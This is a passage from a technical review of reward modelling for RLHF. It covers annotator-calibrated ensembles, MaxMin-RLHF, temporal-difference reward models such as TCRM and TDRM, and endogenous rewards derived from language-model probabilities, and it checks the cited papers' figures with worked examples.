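Halpern and colleagues fit the ensemble in steps:

1. Train one reward model so that σ(score gap) matches the share of annotators who preferred each response.
2. For each pair, subtract the ensemble's predicted share from the actual one to get the residual.
3. Train a new member so that σ(score gap) is as close as possible to the residual.
4. Choose new weights for all the members to minimise the squared error.
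5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the error on held-out data stops falling.

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer y to y′. The first member also prefers y, so the predicted share is 100% and the residual is −0.3. A logistic output can't be negative, so the new member fits the residual best by outputting zero, which means strongly preferring y′. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the two members together then predict the 70% share.

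However, step 3 as written in the paper depends on which response comes first in the data. With y′ first, the actual share is 30%, the predicted share is 0 and the residual is +0.3. A target of 0.3 for y′ over y still trains the new member to prefer y. Adding one half to the residual would give consistent targets of 0.2 for y over y′ and 0.8 for y′ over y.

The team trained eight ensemble members for each of four datasets, starting from fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. It compared the ensembles with a hypothetical single model that always picks the majority's choice. This model has the lowest error possible for a deterministic model, one that, like each member, gives no probabilities. On held-out prompts, two to four members were enough to beat this baseline on every dataset, and the gains levelled off at about six.

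This is a weak baseline. If p is the majority's share, the deterministic model's error on a pair is (1 − p)², while a model that answers "50%" to every question has an error of (p − ½)². The difference is

(p − ½)² − (1 − p)² = p − ¾,

so the model that always answers 50% wins whenever the majority's share averages less than 75%. The table applies this to the published averages for each dataset.

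| Dataset | Pairs | Annotators per pair | Average majority share | Error of "always 50%" minus deterministic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 people | 63% | −0.12 |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 people | 74% | −0.01 |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 reward models | 76% | +0.01 |
| Reddit summaries | 3,217 | 7.6 people | 84% | +0.09 |

On MultiPref and HelpSteer2, a model that has learned nothing would beat the best deterministic one.

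A single model's graded probabilities would make a much better baseline, and the experiment already includes such a model, because step 1 trains the first member to match vote shares. If that member's probabilities fitted as well as the eight-member ensemble, the ensemble would have no advantage in predicting votes, and the reason to use it would be that it provides several distinct members to deploy. If the ensemble fitted clearly better, that would be evidence of preferences that a single score cannot represent, such as the rotated rankings. Both models would need to be judged on the same votes, because a few annotators give only a rough estimate of the true share. With four annotators and a true share of 2/3, even a perfect model has an expected squared error of 0.056.

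Research on classification suggests that either result is possible. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that training one model on the full distribution of labels improves its calibration. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) reports that its ensemble method is better calibrated than such single models. Pairing ensemble members with particular annotators helped when each annotator had labelled many examples. It worked less well on a dataset with 670 annotators, where each member had too little data, and on one with only three. These results apply only loosely to preferences between responses, because class labels don't have to form a ranking.

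### Vote shares do not identify the groups

A well-calibrated ensemble may not correspond to any real groups. Consider two populations, each divided into equal halves.

| Population | One half | Other half | Everyone's second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | C, B, A | B |
| 2 | B, A, C | C, A, B | A |

Every pair splits 50/50 in both populations, so an ensemble that matches one also matches the other, even though the natural compromise is B in the first and A in the second. The rotated rankings are an exception because, if everyone chooses consistently, only those three groups can produce two-to-one splits around the whole cycle. Since different groups can produce the same splits, Halpern and colleagues accept any calibrated ensemble and do not try to recover the groups. An ensemble member's answers sounding like those of a political or demographic group is therefore not enough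 reason to name the member after that group.

Linking two choices by the same person can be enough to tell the two populations apart. People who choose A over B also choose B over C in the first population, but choose C over B in the second. In their 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under some assumptions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the types of people in a population, while one is not. Datasets that drop annotator identifiers no longer show which choices came from the same person.

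### Training for the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) use annotator identities to sort people into a preset number of groups, then train one policy to improve the reward of the worst-served group. To form the groups, the method assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices overall, retrains each model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats until the groups stop changing. During policy training, it repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and makes a PPO update towards that group's reward model.

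The paper also proves that a policy trained on one reward model serves a group less well the smaller the group is and the more its preferences differ from everyone else's. In an experiment with two groups of annotators simulated by GPT-4, a single reward model's accuracy on one group was 70.4% when the groups were the same size, but 42.0%, worse than guessing, when the other group was ten times as large.

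Chakraborty and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter policies for three pairs of simulated groups with opposing preferences. GPT-4 judged how often each policy's answers beat the starting model's. Each cell gives the first group's win rate, then the second's. In the last column, the second group is the minority.

| Pair of groups | MaxMin | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, 10 to 1 |
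|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| 2 | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
| 3 | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

MaxMin's reward models seem to have trained on equal groups, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. MaxMin is ahead in all six cases in that column, but mostly by 1 to 3 points. The test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

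The method also has to compare rewards between groups, but each group's reward model has its own arbitrary zero, so a group whose model happens to give high scores might never count as worst off. Measuring each group's gain over the starting policy would remove this offset, but the scales would still differ, because a group whose members choose less consistently gets smaller score gaps and so smaller apparent gains.

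Later work mostly addresses cost and scarce data. *MPO* (2025) argues that MaxMin training can be unstable and that using several reward models and rounds of reinforcement learning is expensive, so it proposes a post-processing step instead. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) argues that MaxMin treats the groups as having nothing in common. Its reward models share a set of learned features, so a small group can benefit from what it has in common with the others.

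Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, build a separate reward model for each person. A language model discusses examples with the user, suggests what might be guiding their judgements and asks whether that is right. Another language model then reads the whole conversation and predicts how that user would judge new cases. In studies with 30 participants, this method was 9% to 12% more accurate than a version without the reflective discussion. The tasks were judging whether an agent in a simple farming game behaved respectfully and choosing what a self-driving car should do in a dilemma, so the method remains untested on ordinary chatbot responses.

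### Keeping the members separate

Averaging the members' scores discards what they have learned. In the rotated example, suppose each member scores its first choice 1, its second choice 0 and its last choice −1. Every response then averages 0, so training on the average doesn't push the policy towards any of them. The minimum is −1 and the variance is the same for all three responses, so conservative rules can't separate them either.

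When the groups are unequal, the average favours the larger one and training amplifies that advantage. Suppose members with 60% of the weight score a brief answer 0.5 higher than a detailed one, and the rest score it 0.5 lower. The average gap is only 0.1, but under a weak KL penalty the policy would give the brief answer almost every time. Averaging the members' parameters, as WARM does, has much the same effect because it approximates the average score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes the related economic argument that training on one set of priorities works well if those priorities stay fixed, but that if they vary between uses, it is better to keep a wider range of outputs and choose once the priorities are known.

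Halpern and colleagues propose training a separate policy for each member and suggest several ways to use them:

- show the user answers from several policies, or combine them into one statement that most people could accept
- use the policy that best matches a preference the user has stated
- pick a policy at random for each request, in proportion to its weight.

If 60% of users want brief answers and 40% want detailed ones, always being brief pleases 60%. Picking a style at random in those proportions pleases only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²), so random choice makes sense where variety is valuable, as in story writing, but not for a personal assistant. Matching the policy to each user could please everyone, provided that users state their preferences and some ensemble member fits them. Showing users both answers could too, though they would have more to read.

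None of these options suits a question with a right answer. If a fifth of annotators believe the same false claim, a calibrated ensemble should give about a fifth of its weight to members that prefer it. Vote shares can't distinguish such mistakes from differences in values, so a team has to decide which prompts the ensemble should handle. Halpern and colleagues add that on highly contested subjects a neutral answer, or none, may be safer than a range of opinions.

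The researchers took each member's highest-scoring response from 100 responses to each prompt, rather than training the separate policies. When the prompt asked whether the Bible is based on facts, the top responses for the first five members were all cautious and neutral, and differed mainly in length and emphasis. When it asked which sport is hardest, the first and fifth members had the same top response. The researchers selected these prompts as illustrations, so the results don't show how often the members differ in substance.

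## Temporal-difference training: a meaningful score at every token

Every method so far scores a finished response. A policy writes one token at a time, and a score at the end doesn't show which tokens raised or lowered it. Temporal-difference learning trains a prediction towards the prediction made one or more steps later. A reward model trained this way gives each token a score that estimates how good the finished response will be.

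### Why the early scores of a standard reward model mean little

The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the score at the last token. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that the earlier scores can therefore take any value. For example, a model that outputs 0 at every token except the last can still fit the comparisons perfectly.

Early scores tend to be low. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) found that a reward model for Reddit summaries gave negative scores at most tokens before the end-of-text marker. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) attributes the low early scores to incompleteness, since a response looks less finished the earlier it is scored.

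*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) tested whether these scores carry any information. For each pair of responses, it compared the scores halfway through each response and counted how often the preferred response had the higher score. The result was 48% to 60% across seven standard reward models, where guessing gives 50%.

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports seemingly contrary evidence from a small experiment on 50 prompts. A standard reward model's score for the first block of a response had a correlation of 0.51 with the score for the full response, rising to 0.97 by the third block. But this compares responses to different prompts, and some prompts may simply produce higher scores throughout, so it doesn't show that early scores can pick the better of two responses to the same prompt.

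The score after k tokens should be the expected final score, given the text so far:

r(x, first k tokens) = average of r(x, y) over the ways the response might continue.

If half the continuations from some point end with a score of 2 and half with 0, the score at that point should be 1. When the next sentence determines which outcome will follow, the score should move to 2 or 0. The changes from token to token add up to the final score, so they show how much each token contributed.

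This average depends on where the continuations come from. During reward model training they come from the dataset, but during PPO they come from a policy that keeps changing. The score is also a forecast rather than a judgement of the text so far, so a sound first step on a problem that the policy rarely solves should get a low score. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), makes the same distinction between a reward model and a value function, but temporal-difference training uses one network as both.

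### Monte Carlo and temporal-difference targets

The two standard targets for learning such a forecast are the final score the response reached (Monte Carlo) and the model's own score at the next token (temporal difference). Suppose a reward model gives a five-token response the scores 0.2, −0.1, 0.6, 0.5 and 1.0.

| Token | Score | Monte Carlo target | Squared error | Temporal-difference target | Squared error |
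|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.64 | −0.1 | 0.09 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 1.0 | 1.21 | 0.6 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Total | | | 2.26 | | 0.84 |

A parameter λ between 0 and 1 can mix the two. Working backwards from the end,

target at a token = (1 − λ) × next token's score + λ × next token's target.

Setting λ to 0 gives the temporal-difference target, and setting it to 1 gives the Monte Carlo target. With λ at 0.5, the target for the third token is half of 0.5 plus half of 1.0, or 0.75.

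Monte Carlo targets are noisy for early tokens because responses with similar openings can end very differently. Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025) show how temporal differences reduce this noise in a simple model in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*. Each sequence passes at random through layers of W possible states, then ends in one of two classes with equal chance. With 10 states per layer and 200 sequences, about 20 sequences start from any given state. The Monte Carlo estimate averages the outcomes of those 20 sequences, which gives the chance of each class with a standard error of 0.11. The temporal-difference estimate has a standard error of about 0.035 because the paths cross, so it in effect uses all 200 outcomes. With plenty of data, its squared error is W times smaller than the Monte Carlo estimate's.

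In text, paths that diverge never reach the same state again, because a partial response includes everything written before it. Any saving has to come from the network treating similar texts alike, and Maystre and colleagues accept that their theory no longer strictly applies.

Their method, TC-λ, uses the mixed target to train classifiers that predict a label after every token. On four text classification datasets, it usually beat training every token directly on the final label. On medical abstracts, accuracy after four tokens rose from 30.5% to 33.7%, and accuracy on the full text from 81.1% to 81.8%. They also trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to predict whether a solution to a school maths problem would be correct. After eight tokens, it ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one almost 70% of the time.

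That is accurate enough to save computation in best-of-n sampling. The system writes the first 10 tokens of 2n solutions, keeps the better-scoring half and finishes only those. If solutions are 100 tokens long, this uses 110n tokens instead of 100n, but the finished solutions are better on average. To reach the same accuracy, the method needed 23% to 33% fewer tokens than ordinary best-of-n.

Targets closer to Monte Carlo work better for long responses. With λ at 0.95, a common setting, the final reward has a direct weight of only 0.6% in the target for a token 100 places earlier. The rest comes from the model's own later predictions, so if those start out wrong, corrections are slow to reach earlier tokens. Yuan and colleagues therefore set λ to 1 for the value function when training a policy on competition mathematics. This change and training the value function in advance together raised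 the policy's score on the AIME competition from 5.6 to 49.0. Maystre and colleagues found that λ between 0.8 and 0.98 worked best for classifying full texts, which means looking about 5 to 50 tokens ahead.

### Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling

Nikulkov, at Meta, uses both kinds of target. Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM) keeps the Bradley-Terry loss on the final scores and adds two terms for each response in the pair. With r_k as the score after token k and r_K as the final score, the terms are

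look-ahead = Σ (r_k − r_K)²
smoothness = Σ (r_k − r_(k+1))²
loss = Bradley-Terry loss + 0.01 × look-ahead + 0.1 × smoothness.

Both sums run over every token before the last. In the five-token example, they are 2.26 and 0.84, so they add 0.0226 + 0.084, or about 0.107, to the loss. If the rejected response ended with a score of 0, the Bradley-Terry loss would be 0.31.

Training holds the second score in each bracket fixed as a target. The look-ahead term therefore pulls the first token's score of 0.2 up towards 1.0, while the smoothness term pulls it down towards −0.1. At these weights the downward pull is nearly four times as strong, but it reverses later in training, once the second token's score has risen.

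The look-ahead term is lowest when each score equals the expected final score. To see why, take one partial response and let m be the average final score over its continuations. For any score f,

average of (final − f)² = average of (final − m)² + (m − f)².

The first part doesn't depend on f, and the second is zero only when f = m. If the final score is 2 or 0 with equal chance, f = 1 gives an average squared error of 1, while f = 2 gives 2.

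The smoothness term gives the same answer one token at a time. The score just before the last token is trained toward the average final score. The score before that is trained toward the average of those averages, which is again the average final score. This argument requires fixed targets, because if training could also move them, the best score at a token would lie halfway between the previous score and the expected next one.

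### Accuracy halfway through a response

Nikulkov trained TCRM from Llama 3.1 8B and six sizes of Qwen3, using 90% of Skywork's preference pairs and testing on the rest. The table compares it with a standard reward model, TC-λ and ImplicitPRM, which computes its scores from a language model's probabilities (covered in the next section). Each cell gives accuracy at the end of the responses, then halfway through.

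| Base model | Standard | ImplicitPRM | TC-λ | TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5%, 52.3% | 79.8%, 75.3% | 86.5%, 54.9% | 86.5%, 57.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3%, 52.0% | 83.0%, 77.8% | 90.0%, 62.0% | 90.4%, 74.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2%, 60.1% | 83.4%, 79.7% | 92.5%, 86.3% | 93.6%, 88.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6%, 51.1% | 84.4%, 79.8% | 92.3%, 71.7% | 92.5%, 84.7% |

TCRM greatly improves the halfway scores of the larger models without changing final accuracy. ImplicitPRM gives better halfway scores with the smaller Qwen models, but lowers final accuracy by 6 to 11 points across the models tested.

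The comparison with TC-λ is less conclusive because the two methods are similar. Nikulkov adapted TC-λ to preferences by adding its mixed target, with λ at 0.95, to a Bradley-Terry loss. At that setting, a target depends on scores about 19 tokens ahead on average, whereas TCRM's look-ahead term links every token directly to the final score. A higher λ might close much of the gap.

Response length may also make the halfway test easier. A model can infer a response's full length from the length of its first half, so if people in this dataset tended to prefer longer or shorter responses, length alone would raise the accuracy. On pairs from a different dataset of helpful and harmless replies, a TCRM trained on Skywork's pairs was right 58.0% of the time halfway through and 62.6% at the end.

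### Too much smoothing

Both added terms fall to zero if a model gives every token the same score, so only the Bradley-Terry loss keeps the scores informative. The next table shows Nikulkov's results from training Llama 3.1 8B with one term at a time. Each cell again gives final accuracy, then halfway accuracy.

| Weight of the term | Smoothness only | Look-ahead only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92.4%, 55.3% | 92.7%, 77.9% |
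| 0.1 | 92.4%, 61.1% | 88.3%, 66.8% |
| 1 | 91.9%, 75.5% | 72.8%, 68.4% |
| 3 | 91.5%, 82.1% | 79.7%, 65.4% |
| 10 | 87.3%, 76.7% | not tested |

A small weight on either term lowers accuracy almost not at all, but a large weight lowers both accuracies. Fixing the targets cannot fully protect the final score, because the same network parameters produce all the scores. With the weights TCRM uses, the two terms together reach 84.7% accuracy at the halfway point, better than either term alone.

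The evidence for fixed targets is contradictory. Nikulkov writes that final accuracy falls faster when the look-ahead targets can move, but the published figures show the reverse. At a weight of 1, final accuracy is 72.8% with fixed targets and 83.8% with moving ones. Either the labels on the two sets of results are swapped or the practical argument for fixed targets is wrong. The mathematical argument for fixing the smoothness targets doesn't depend on these figures.

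Nikulkov also checked whether the early scores are expected final scores. If they were, the remaining error (the final score minus the current score) would be uncorrelated with the current score. The two were positively correlated, so high scores tended to rise further and low scores to fall further, which means the forecasts were too cautious. The early scores were also too low for chosen responses and too high for rejected ones, but even a perfect forecast would show this pattern, since nobody knows at the first token which response will win.

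### Finding wrong steps and replacing the value function

Scores at every token can help locate mistakes. In one example, a response listing the first ten Fibonacci numbers gave 10 instead of 8. TCRM's score dropped sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered over the later numbers, which were correct, while a standard model's scores fluctuated throughout.

ProcessBench tests this on mathematics by having models identify the first wrong step in a solution, if there is one. A model gets a high F1 score only if it both finds errors and recognizes when a solution has none. Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, usually learn from labels on the steps, but TCRM learned only from whether final answers were correct.

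| Model | Training labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72 billion parameters | Steps | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7 billion | Steps | 73.5 |
| TCRM, 8 billion | Final answers | 44.9 |
| ImplicitPRM, 8 billion | Final answers | 43.2 |
| TCRM, 8 billion | General preferences | 23.7 |

Model size explains little of the gap to the best model, since the 7-billion-parameter version is nearly as good. Step labels and a base model specialised in mathematics probably explain most of it. TCRM's lead over ImplicitPRM is small and comes from harder problems, as ImplicitPRM scored higher on school mathematics (72.1 against 68.9). In the last row, which matters most for ordinary RLHF, a TCRM trained on general preferences did much worse at finding errors in mathematics, even though its halfway accuracy on preferences was high.

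TCRM can also serve as the value function in PPO, either frozen or with a LoRA adapter that keeps training. Both versions cut peak GPU memory by 27%, from 75 to 55 gigabytes. The frozen version also shortened each training step by 19%, while the adapter version lengthened it by 2%.

Gemini 3 Pro compared answers from the adapter version of TCRM and an ordinary PPO policy on 1,000 prompts. It preferred the TCRM policy's answer 33.7% of the time and the ordinary policy's 34.3%. The rest were ties or verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. The difference has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the two policies are similar, though a gap of a few points is possible. The faster frozen version was not compared this way, but a separate reward model gave its responses scores comparable to those of ordinary PPO.

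### TDRM: temporal differences between reasoning steps

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *TDRM*, score whole reasoning steps instead of tokens. Unlike TCRM, their method trains on data that mark each step as correct or incorrect. The target for step t looks n steps ahead:

target = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + … + γ^(n−1) r_(t+n−1) + γ^n V_(t+n).

Here r is the reward for a step, V is the model's current prediction and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The reward depends on the step's label and length, and lies between 1 and 2 for a correct step and between −10 and 0 for a wrong one. The method clips each target to the range 0 to 1, then trains the model's predicted probability towards it.

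Take n = 1 and γ = 0.9, and suppose that the model gives the next step a value of 0.8.

| Step | Reward | Before limiting | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1.72 | 1 |
| Wrong | −5 | −4.28 | 0 |
| Wrong | −0.3 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

With one-step targets, the published formula therefore gives every correct step a target of 1, the same as its label. The next step's value matters only for wrong steps whose reward is close to zero. Looking further ahead changes the targets more, because a correct step just before a heavily penalised mistake then gets a target of 0.

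TDRM's reported gain of up to 6.6% in best-of-n sampling is relative. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, choosing among 1,024 solutions gave 58.4% accuracy with TDRM and 54.8% with a model trained only on final answers. A model trained on the same kind of step labels as TDRM, but without temporal differences, reached 56.2%, so temporal differences account for at most 2.2 points, or 11 problems. When the reward models were built on Llama 3.1 8B and chose among 128 solutions, the model without temporal differences did better, with 44.4% accuracy against TDRM's 43.2%. The choice of n made no consistent difference.

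The 23.7% gain comes from tree search, which builds a solution by repeatedly choosing the highest-scoring continuation. The baseline is again the model trained only on final answers, which never learned to score unfinished solutions.

For policy training, the team combined TDRM with a program that checks the final answer:

reward = 0.2 × TDRM score + 0.8 × checker's result.

The algorithm uses a single TDRM score per solution, from the second-to-last step, and GRPO gives every token in that solution the same advantage. So although the reward model scores every step, the policy doesn't receive separate feedback for each step.

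Temporal differences contributed little to the data savings. The paper reports that training on 2,500 prompts matched a baseline that used 50,100. But with 2,500 prompts and the checker alone, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math policy averaged 35.8, compared with the baseline's 30.2. Adding TDRM raised this to 36.6. For the 7-billion-parameter version, TDRM raised the average over five tests from 44.9 to 47.6, almost entirely because the policy solved 11 AIME problems instead of 7.

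When TDRM was the only reward, seven of the eight policies did worse than with the checker alone, and four ended below their starting point. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math policy fell from 31.5 to 27.5. Smoother step scores evidently did not make the reward model safe to optimise on its own.

### Spreading a judgement over tokens does not correct it

In TCRM, the targets for early tokens are the model's own later scores. If the model overrates lists by 0.5, its final score for a list contains that error, and both added terms train the earlier scores to predict it. The score then rises at the first bullet point instead of at the end. If a team used the changes in score as rewards for individual tokens, they would still add up to the same final score, so the policy would gain just as much from writing a list. It might learn the habit faster, because the reward arrives at the token that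 caused it.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, also argue that once the preference data are fixed, deriving a value function from a reward model adds no new information. They therefore skip the reward model and train a value function directly with temporal differences, using either ratings or scores of 1 for chosen responses and −1 for rejected ones. On RewardBench, their 8-billion-parameter value model scored lower than a Bradley-Terry model on ordinary chat (88.3 against 95.5) but higher on difficult chat (67.5 against 58.5) and reasoning (79.2 against 65.4). A Mistral version showed the same pattern. The loss and the form of the labels changed along with the target, so these results can't isolate the effect of temporal differences. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the model may inherit biases from the preference data.

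The extra terms could still help indirectly by discouraging overfitting. On RewardBench 2, TCRM raised the score from 47.4 to 53.2 with Qwen3 8B and from 67.3 to 68.1 with Llama 3.1 8B, but lowered it from 72.2 to 71.1 with Qwen3 14B. Results were also mixed on datasets the models weren't trained on. TCRM raised final accuracy on UltraFeedback from 71.7% to 75.4% for models trained on Skywork's pairs, but lowered accuracy on the helpful and harmless replies from 58.1% to 56.5% for models trained on UltraFeedback. The gains may be real for some models, but they don't show that TCRM removes systematic errors such as a bias towards lists.

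Using people's labels as the targets would avoid relying on the model's own scores. Rashid and colleagues cut both responses in a pair to the same length and apply the Bradley-Terry loss to the shortened versions, repeating this for every length. With enough data, the score difference gives the chance that people prefer the full response that follows one opening to the full response that follows the other. This chance can differ from the one implied by the expected score. Suppose an opening leads equally often to a final score of 4 or −1, and the competing response scores 0. The expected score is 1.5, which as a score gap would mean an 82% chance of winning. The actual chance is the average of σ(4) and σ(−1), about 63%. But the label still applies to the whole response, so this method doesn't show which part people liked either.

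TCRM is no better than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model at representing preference cycles or disagreement between people. Its early scores are also ambiguous. A score of 1 halfway through a response may mean that every continuation will score 1, or that half will score 2 and half 0. This ambiguity comes from uncertainty about what the policy will write next, which is separate from epistemic uncertainty about the reward and from annotator disagreement.

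### Could temporal differences be combined with an ensemble?

No published study appears to have trained an ensemble of preference reward models with temporal-difference targets. The closest work uses several value functions in policy training. In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained two small value functions from the same pretrained model on the same data, and the two behaved almost identically. Giving each one different responses to every prompt made their predictions differ, and averaging those predictions guided the policy better. Two value functions were enough, and adding more increased computation without a proportional gain.

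*CDE* (2025) trains several value heads on resampled responses and rewards the policy for exploring where they disagree. An ensemble of reward models should instead make the policy cautious where its members disagree, because a policy that seeks disagreement would also seek out reward model errors. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) uses ensemble disagreement to choose training data for process reward models, and *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) also describes this use.

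An ensemble of TCRMs could show where in a response its members begin to disagree. Changes in score from token to token could be compared across members without centring, because subtracting one score from the next cancels each member's arbitrary constant. Each member would need to use its own later scores as targets, since training them all towards a shared average would remove the disagreement. As with any ensemble, comparing members would not reveal errors that they all share.

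## Rewards taken from a pretrained language model

The reward models described so far all learned from preferences, ratings or other labels. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response before anyone collects comparisons, and several methods turn such probabilities into a reward. Some of these methods need no preference data, while others add a stage of pretraining so that the model learns more from each later label. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs as many comparisons as an ordinary reward model but has no scoring head.

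### The endogenous reward

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward function, which they call the endogenous reward. They use inverse reinforcement learning, a method for finding a reward that would make an expert's behaviour optimal. Here the expert is whoever wrote the training text, and each token is an action.

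Let s be the text so far, a the next token and s′ the text with a added. The network first computes a number for each possible token, called a logit and written f(s, a), and then turns the logits into probabilities:

π(a|s) = e^(f(s, a)/α) / Σ e^(f(s, b)/α).

The sum runs over all tokens b, and α is a constant, usually 1. A Q-function gives the expected total future reward after an action. The "soft" version adds a bonus for keeping the policy random, and its optimal policy has the same form as the formula above, with Q in place of f. Finding the Q-function that best explains the training text is therefore the same problem as next-token training, so the logits are a solution.

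The soft Bellman equation connects Q to the reward for a single token:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′), where V(s) = α log Σ e^(Q(s, b)/α).

Li and colleagues solve this for r and put the logits in place of Q. Since f(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s), the result is

r(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′).

When these rewards are added up over a response, each V between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The V after the final token is zero by convention, which leaves

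total reward = α log π(y|x) + V(x).

V(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when those responses are compared. The endogenous reward of a finished response is its log-probability plus a constant.

This favours short responses. With α at 1, a one-token reply with a log-probability of −1 scores −1, while a 40-token reply whose tokens have an average log-probability of −0.1 scores −4, even though its tokens are much more predictable on average. The 3-point difference gives the short reply a predicted 95% chance of being preferred.

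A language model also splits an answer's probability among its possible wordings. Suppose a model gives the right answer 80% of the time, spread evenly over 100 wordings, and a wrong answer 20% of the time, always in the same words. Each correct wording has a probability of 0.8%, so if the reward is the natural log of the probability, the wrong answer scores 3.2 higher than any of them.

The rewards for single tokens are less well defined than their sum. Adding 5 to every logit at one position changes neither the probabilities nor the training loss, but it raises V there by 5, which moves 5 points of reward from one token to the next. An earlier paper makes the gap visible. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned language models with the usual next-token loss plus a penalty on

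[V(s) + log π(a|s) − γV(s′)]²,

where the expression in brackets is the token's reward, up to scale, and γ is a discount. If the penalty's weight is zero, the loss is ordinary next-token training and V drops out of it, so nothing determines V. With the penalty, their models performed as well or better and wrote more varied text.

### Results on preference benchmarks

Li and colleagues tested the reward on RM-Bench, a set of response pairs for checking whether reward models detect subtle errors regardless of style. They took the reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared it with the same model prompted as a judge in three ways. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, is the best of the four trained reward models they list.

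| Reward | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
| Skywork, trained on preferences | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |
| Judge: probability of "yes, a good response" | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 64.6 |
| Judge: is response 2 better than response 1? | 55.1 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 80.4 | 61.4 |
| Judge: score from 1 to 10 | 42.7 | 29.8 | 15.5 | 75.5 | 44.2 |

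The endogenous reward matches Skywork overall only because of its large lead in chat, and it trails in the other three domains. The overall difference of 0.1 points isn't meaningful, especially as the published averages don't always match the domain scores (the first row's scores average 71.5).

The test also doesn't show that pretraining alone is enough. The theory covers only next-token training, but Qwen's developers had already trained the Instruct model on preferences, so human judgements had shaped its probabilities.

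The tested score also differs from the plain log-probability because the team weighted the tokens' rewards unequally. The first token's reward had a weight of 1, the second's 0.93, the third's 0.93², and so on down to a floor of 0.03, which the weights reach after about 50 tokens. Leaving out the V terms, this would cut the one-token reply's lead in the earlier example from 3 points to about 0.35. But with unequal weights the V terms no longer cancel, so the score depends on their values, which next-token training doesn't determine.

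Because the reward is a probability given the prompt, an instruction in the prompt can change it. Li and colleagues put a description of one of four fields before each question and measured how often the response preferred in each field received the highest reward.

| Instruction | Academic | Business | Literature and art | Entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 76.9% | 67.2% | 57.5% | 52.6% |
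| Business | 65.1% | 69.2% | 51.4% | 51.2% |
| Literature and art | 32.0% | 32.9% | 63.0% | 36.1% |
| Entertainment | 30.4% | 38.7% | 38.7% | 72.1% |

Each instruction works best in its own field, whereas an ordinary reward model would need retraining to adapt in this way. However, the task suits the method, because an academic-sounding answer is more probable after a request for one, whether or not it is good.

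### Is the training text written by an expert?

The derivation assumes that an expert wrote the training text, choosing each response with a probability that rises exponentially with its true reward. Web text doesn't fit this assumption. If people repeat a misconception ten times as often as its correction, a model that has learned the text perfectly gives the misconception a reward 2.3 points higher (the natural log of 10).

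Li and colleagues prove that if the assumption holds, the predicted preference probability is off by at most αHε/2, where H is the response length and ε is the largest error in any token's log-probability. For a 500-token response with α = 1, this limit is informative only if ε is below 0.004, because a probability can never be off by more than 1.

They also prove that training a model on its own endogenous reward makes the upper bound on its shortfall from the expert grow with H instead of H². A smaller upper bound doesn't prove that the trained policy is better, and the derivation suggests a simpler account of what the training does. If the bonus for randomness stays in place, the original model is already the optimal policy for its own reward, because the reward was defined that way. Any change must therefore come from removing or outweighing the bonus.

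The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty shows the effect. With the plain log-probability as the reward and the original model π₀ as the starting point, the optimal policy is proportional to

π₀ · e^(α log π₀ / β) = π₀^(1 + α/β).

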